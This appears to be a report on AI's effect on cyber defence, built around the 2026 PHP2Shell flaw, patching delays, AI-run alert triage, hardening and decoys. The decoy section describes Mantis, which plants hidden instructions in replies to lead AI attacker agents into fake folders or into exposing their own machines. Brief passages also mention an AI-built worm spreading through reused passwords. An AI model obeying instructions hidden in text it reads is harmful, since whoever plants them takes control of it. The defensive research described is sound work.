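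PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, shows what early access can and cannot speed up. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes scanning PHP with Claude Mythos, then joining Patch the Planet and using an OpenAI tool to check reported flaws. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

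*How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes PHP's security team as a small group of volunteers and paid contractors with limited time. AI helps the team test reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. Better models create more work for the team and take over only part of it.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, thinks AI is still worse at fixing flaws than at exploiting them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). DARPA's results partly support him, since the systems found more flaws than they could patch. An exploit only has to work once, while a patch has to fix the flaw without breaking any program that depends on the old code.

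### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP's worst flaw of the year had been known since 2024, when a developer fixing a problem from PHP's first outside security audit in years noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request reached its memory limit. Nobody found a way to exploit this, and every fix the security team considered had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. The team needed consensus and could not reach it, so the work stalled repeatedly. The PHP Foundation later called the delay a structural failure.

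The security company Calif began auditing PHP with AI on 30 July 2026. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported a way to take over a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The coincidence suggests anyone with a similar model could have found it.

The team then made the repair its top priority, but released the patches only on 21 October, 71 days after the report. DARPA's systems needed about 45 minutes per task. Much of the difference is because the flaw was in code that handles nearly every request, where a bad repair could have broken websites around the world. The maintainers also used some of the time to give the patches to the largest web hosts in advance (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*).

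On 20 October, shortly before the patches were public, the catalogue numbers of the flaw and a related one, together known as PHP2Shell, began circulating online. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a statement from Amazon that one of its decoy servers had already recorded an attempt to use the exploit on 17 October. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of it. Several other attackers tried it in the early hours of 21 October, still before the patches were public. Some website owners took their sites offline until they could update.

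Attempts then multiplied, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports mass activity soon after the release, but few of the attempts worked. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass exploitation. A day later, Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, had still not seen a successful attack in data from their security company, Wiz. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, notes that the security industry came under scrutiny because the threats it had warned of were slow to appear.

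Later findings are more serious but still few. The company Dream, also quoted by Tsai, reports what looked like a Chinese AI-assisted campaign that took full control of 25 servers, some in an environment linked to the US government. The attacker combined PHP2Shell with a second exploit. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes another suspected campaign that slowly probed 216 selected servers. The article originally also reported a break-in at a European government agency, but Unit 42 withdrew the claim that PHP2Shell had caused it.

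At least one of the patches was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers fixed another seven critical flaws in November, one of which resulted from an incomplete October patch.

Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. Whittaker thinks that early patching by the big hosts prevented many break-ins, but also that defenders were lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. An explanation by the computer scientist Steve Bagley, which Tsai links to, supports the point about luck. The attack needs several requests to reach the same part of the server, and other visitors' requests get in the way on a busy website. If this was the main reason there was so little damage, a flaw that is easier to exploit could do much more.

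WordPress, a program that runs many of the websites built on PHP, had a flaw in July that was easier to exploit. Exploits that worked against arbitrary targets soon became public, and Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* reports that several attackers used them successfully. Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) reports that its firewall blocked more than 11 million attempts on the sites of a small share of its customers. But WordPress forced an automatic update on affected sites, and Wordfence expected most of them to be safe soon afterward. This is stronger evidence for defenders than the PHP case, because the protection didn't depend on the exploit being difficult.

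### Why finished patches wait

A patch protects a machine only after somebody installs it. Wiz's data on the two emergencies allow a rough comparison.

| Flaw | What Wiz counted | Decline | Time after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress, July 2026 | Organisations exposing a vulnerable server | 60% | One day |
| PHP, October 2026 | Organisations exposing a vulnerable machine | 48% | About a week |
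| PHP, October 2026 | Exposed vulnerable machines | 67% | About six days |

Both declines are much faster than usual, since it normally takes 43 days to fix half of all serious flaws. If the number of exposed PHP machines had kept falling at the same pace, it would have halved about every four days. At that rate, the operator in the simple model's worked example would need a new exploit of equal reach about every three weeks instead of every 248 days.

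That pace is unlikely to last, because the most attentive owners act first. The figures cover organisations that Wiz can see, which are probably better protected than most, and some owners may have disconnected their machines instead of patching them. A widely reported emergency also gets much more attention than an ordinary flaw.

Owners often have good reasons to delay patching. A company's own programs may rely on behaviour that a patch changes, so its staff first try the patch on a copy of the system. Many patches also need a restart, which a bank or hospital has to schedule for a quiet period. In other cases nobody applies the patch, because the contractor who set up the server has left or the small business that owns it doesn't know it exists.

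AI can shorten the testing of updates by writing and running checks, and it may help an organisation find forgotten servers. It can't remove the need for a restart, and somebody still has to give it access to the machines and accept responsibility if an update fails.

The risks of rushed patching became clear in November 2026, when a series of outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and others. On 17 November, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information went offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had failed to come back online after they were patched in response to the PHP alert. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance.

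The NSA outage is the only one an official has tied so directly to PHP. Microsoft traced its own outage to a defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer, months before the PHP patches. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. So it would be wrong to treat the whole series as a side effect of AI.

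Still, the general danger is plausible. Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security told The Straits Times that emergency patches now enter core systems within hours, often without full testing. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some patches for flaws found by AI have caused system failures. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly raises the risk of downtime. An organisation that suffers such a failure may wait longer to patch next time, which would give botnet operators more time to infect its machines.

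Organisations could reduce this risk by rushing fewer patches. The Straits Times quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, who counted 100,000 newly published flaws in 2026 by mid-November, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363. An organisation that treated every published flaw as an emergency would rush through about 73 patches for each flaw known to have been used. AI that predicted which flaws attackers would use might therefore help organisations more than AI that found additional ones.

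VulnCheck counted 422 exploited flaws in 2025, out of just over 40,000 published. If this count is comparable with the earlier one, the number of published flaws grew about two and a half times, while the number that attackers used more than tripled. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but defenders don't appear to be using up the supply of exploitable flaws.

### Detecting and responding to attacks

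Many companies pay a team of analysts, known as a security operations centre, to decide which alerts signal real attacks. Some vendors now sell centres in which AI agents do much or all of this work. The vendors argue that attackers move at machine speed and that only AI can keep up.

Writing on MalwareTech, Hutchins rejects both parts of the argument. He points out that analysts have used machine learning for more than a decade, and he knows of no provider that avoids generative AI altogether. The vendors are therefore selling greater reliance on AI. He considers that approach unproven, partly because AI-run attacks are still too rare to test it.

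His main objection is that confirming the alert is only part of containing an attack. Somebody also has to disconnect the machine and replace any stolen passwords, or the attacker can log in again. A company has to do all this before the attacker moves on from the first machine, which in 2025 took 29 minutes on average and 27 seconds in the fastest case.

Suppose an analyst takes 20 minutes to confirm an alert and the company takes another 10 to cut off the machine. The average attacker escapes in 29 minutes, so the company is one minute too late. An AI that confirms the alert in one minute cuts the total to 11 minutes, and the company catches the attacker in time. But if cutting off the machine takes 30 minutes, the attacker escapes even if the AI confirms the alert instantly.

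AI-run monitoring can help, but mainly at companies that already respond quickly. Hutchins accepts that any gain in speed would reduce attackers' success, as long as accuracy doesn't suffer. But he estimates that a language model would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to process as much attack data as there is text in his article.

He would rather have security software respond automatically to the clearest warning signs, such as a program copying stored passwords. It could immediately disconnect the machine and lock the account. Most products can already do this without generative AI.

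Whether automatic disconnection is sensible depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, L the loss if the attacker continues and c the cost of disconnecting a healthy machine. Disconnecting is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × c

If disconnecting an employee's computer costs $200 in lost time and a successful attack costs $1 million, the company should disconnect it even if only one alert in 5,000 is real. If the computer runs a production line and stopping the line costs $200,000, the chance that the alert is real has to exceed one in six. AI that judges alerts more accurately would be most useful for computers like the one on the production line, where acting on every alert is too expensive.

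Some attackers try not to trigger alerts. The security company CYFIRMA told The Hacker News that the campaign against 216 PHP servers probes them slowly and abandons a machine as soon as anyone blocks it. Alarms that react only to a large number of requests will probably not go off. AI might connect weak signals from many machines, but it would need access to all their records, and different organisations own the servers.

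### Hardening

Hutchins has more confidence in hardening, which means changing a system so that common attacks fail even when nobody responds. For example, Windows can store password data where malware on the machine cannot read it, and can give each computer a different administrator password. Companies can also stop most employees' computers from contacting each other, since few need to.

The experiments with AI attackers support this advice. Reused and unchanged passwords helped the worm built by Guan and colleagues spread and, in one run, come back. Different passwords and divided networks would have made both much harder, however quickly the worm adapted.

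Hardening also protects a network for longer than a fast response does, because defenders don't have to outpace the attacker each time. But it isn't permanent. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network, which had stopped an older model. Even the fastest run took more than five hours, which would have given an alert company time to respond. Hardening and detection therefore work better together than Hutchins's criticism of AI monitoring might suggest.

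### Decoys that waste an attacker's time

Defenders have used decoy systems for decades, mostly to learn what attackers are doing. Amazon's early warning about PHP came from one. Decoys are more useful against AI attackers, because a language model reads the text a target sends it and may follow instructions hidden in that text.

In 2024, Dario Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis, which sets up decoy services that look easy to break into. When an AI agent connects, the decoy hides instructions in its replies. These can lead the agent through an endless set of fake folders or trick it into exposing its own machine to the defender. In their tests, Mantis succeeded against AI attackers more than 95% of the time.

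Those results come from laboratory tests of older models. Developers have since trained models to resist hidden instructions, and an operator could filter the replies before the model reads them. The instructions have no effect on an ordinary script. In another project, Palisade Research ran decoys on the internet for about three months and recorded more than eight million hacking attempts, only eight of which seemed to come from AI agents. Decoys designed for AI would have done little to stop the rest.

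A decoy can also waste an agent's time without any trick. The worm built by Guan and colleagues made hundreds of requests to its model for each target. If a worm spends as long on a decoy as on a real machine, the infection rate falls in proportion to the share of decoys in the network. In the worked example, decoys would have to make up about two fifths of all apparent machines to bring an R of 1.7 below 1, and nearly three quarters to do the same for an R of 3.6.

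A company could set up enough decoys on its own network, where one server can imitate many computers. Doing this across the whole internet would be hopeless, and a botnet like Mirai spends so little time on each address that decoys barely slow it down. A careful operator could also learn to recognise them. Decoys are therefore most promising against slow, expensive AI attackers inside organisations that already take security seriously.

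### Machines that defenders' AI does not reach

Defenders have some advantages. A company such as Microsoft can search source code that outsiders cannot see. Attackers can read open-source software like PHP too, so its defenders depend more on better models and an earlier start. PHP's patches came 71 days after Calif's report, which is less time than open-weight models lag behind the best models. That is somewhat reassuring, but the attempt on 17 October shows that having better AI doesn't keep a vulnerability secret.

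The ability to update many machines at once is probably worth more. According to Tsai, the hosting company DreamHost announced soon after the PHP release that it had patched its entire network. Customers of such a company don't need to know about the flaw.

Attackers have the easier task in other respects. Hutchins notes that an attacking AI usually learns at once whether a step has worked, while a defending AI has to reconstruct what the attacker did, keep services running and stay within the law. A botnet operator can also choose among all the machines on the internet, and so doesn't have to defeat the best defences if enough machines are undefended.

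| Machines | Who can patch them | What defenders' AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Websites at a large host | The host, for all customers together | Earlier discovery, with patches installed centrally |
| Devices and programs with automatic updates | The software maker | Earlier discovery, with little work for the owner |
| Servers that organisations run themselves | Their own staff, after testing | Faster testing and detection, if the organisation can use them |
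| Servers on PHP 8.1 or older | Nobody, through an official release | Mostly better reasons to upgrade |
| Old routers, cameras and TV boxes | Often nobody | Very little on the device itself |

The PHP emergency left machines behind in this way. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that versions 8.1 and older get no official fix, so owners of these servers have to move to a newer version, which may break an old website. Shriki and colleagues found that the share of exposed vulnerable machines running version 7.3 or earlier fell from 8.3% to 5.7% in five days. Some owners evidently acted, so an old version doesn't always mean that a server is neglected.

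Home devices are the larger problem because they already make up most of the machines in botnets. Defenders' AI may even put these devices at greater risk by revealing flaws that nobody will patch.

An AI that needs powerful servers to run itself would find fewer neglected targets. The exception would be unprotected AI systems, which the agent that Symantec found looks for. Defenders could use AI to scan for these systems and warn their owners, which would take relatively few resources.

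In the worked example, even if AI let defenders immediately patch every machine they could reach, R would be five times the share of machines they couldn't reach. If that share were 30%, R would be 1.5, and a botnet could survive on those machines.

Cleaning infected devices faster would make the botnet shrink. Quarantine as effective as in the Mirai trial would lower R, the average number of devices each infected device goes on to infect, from 1.5 to about 0.8. The provider in that trial didn't know about most of its infected customers, so AI that recognised infected homes from their network traffic could help a lot. But it would not give providers a stronger incentive to restrict paying customers.
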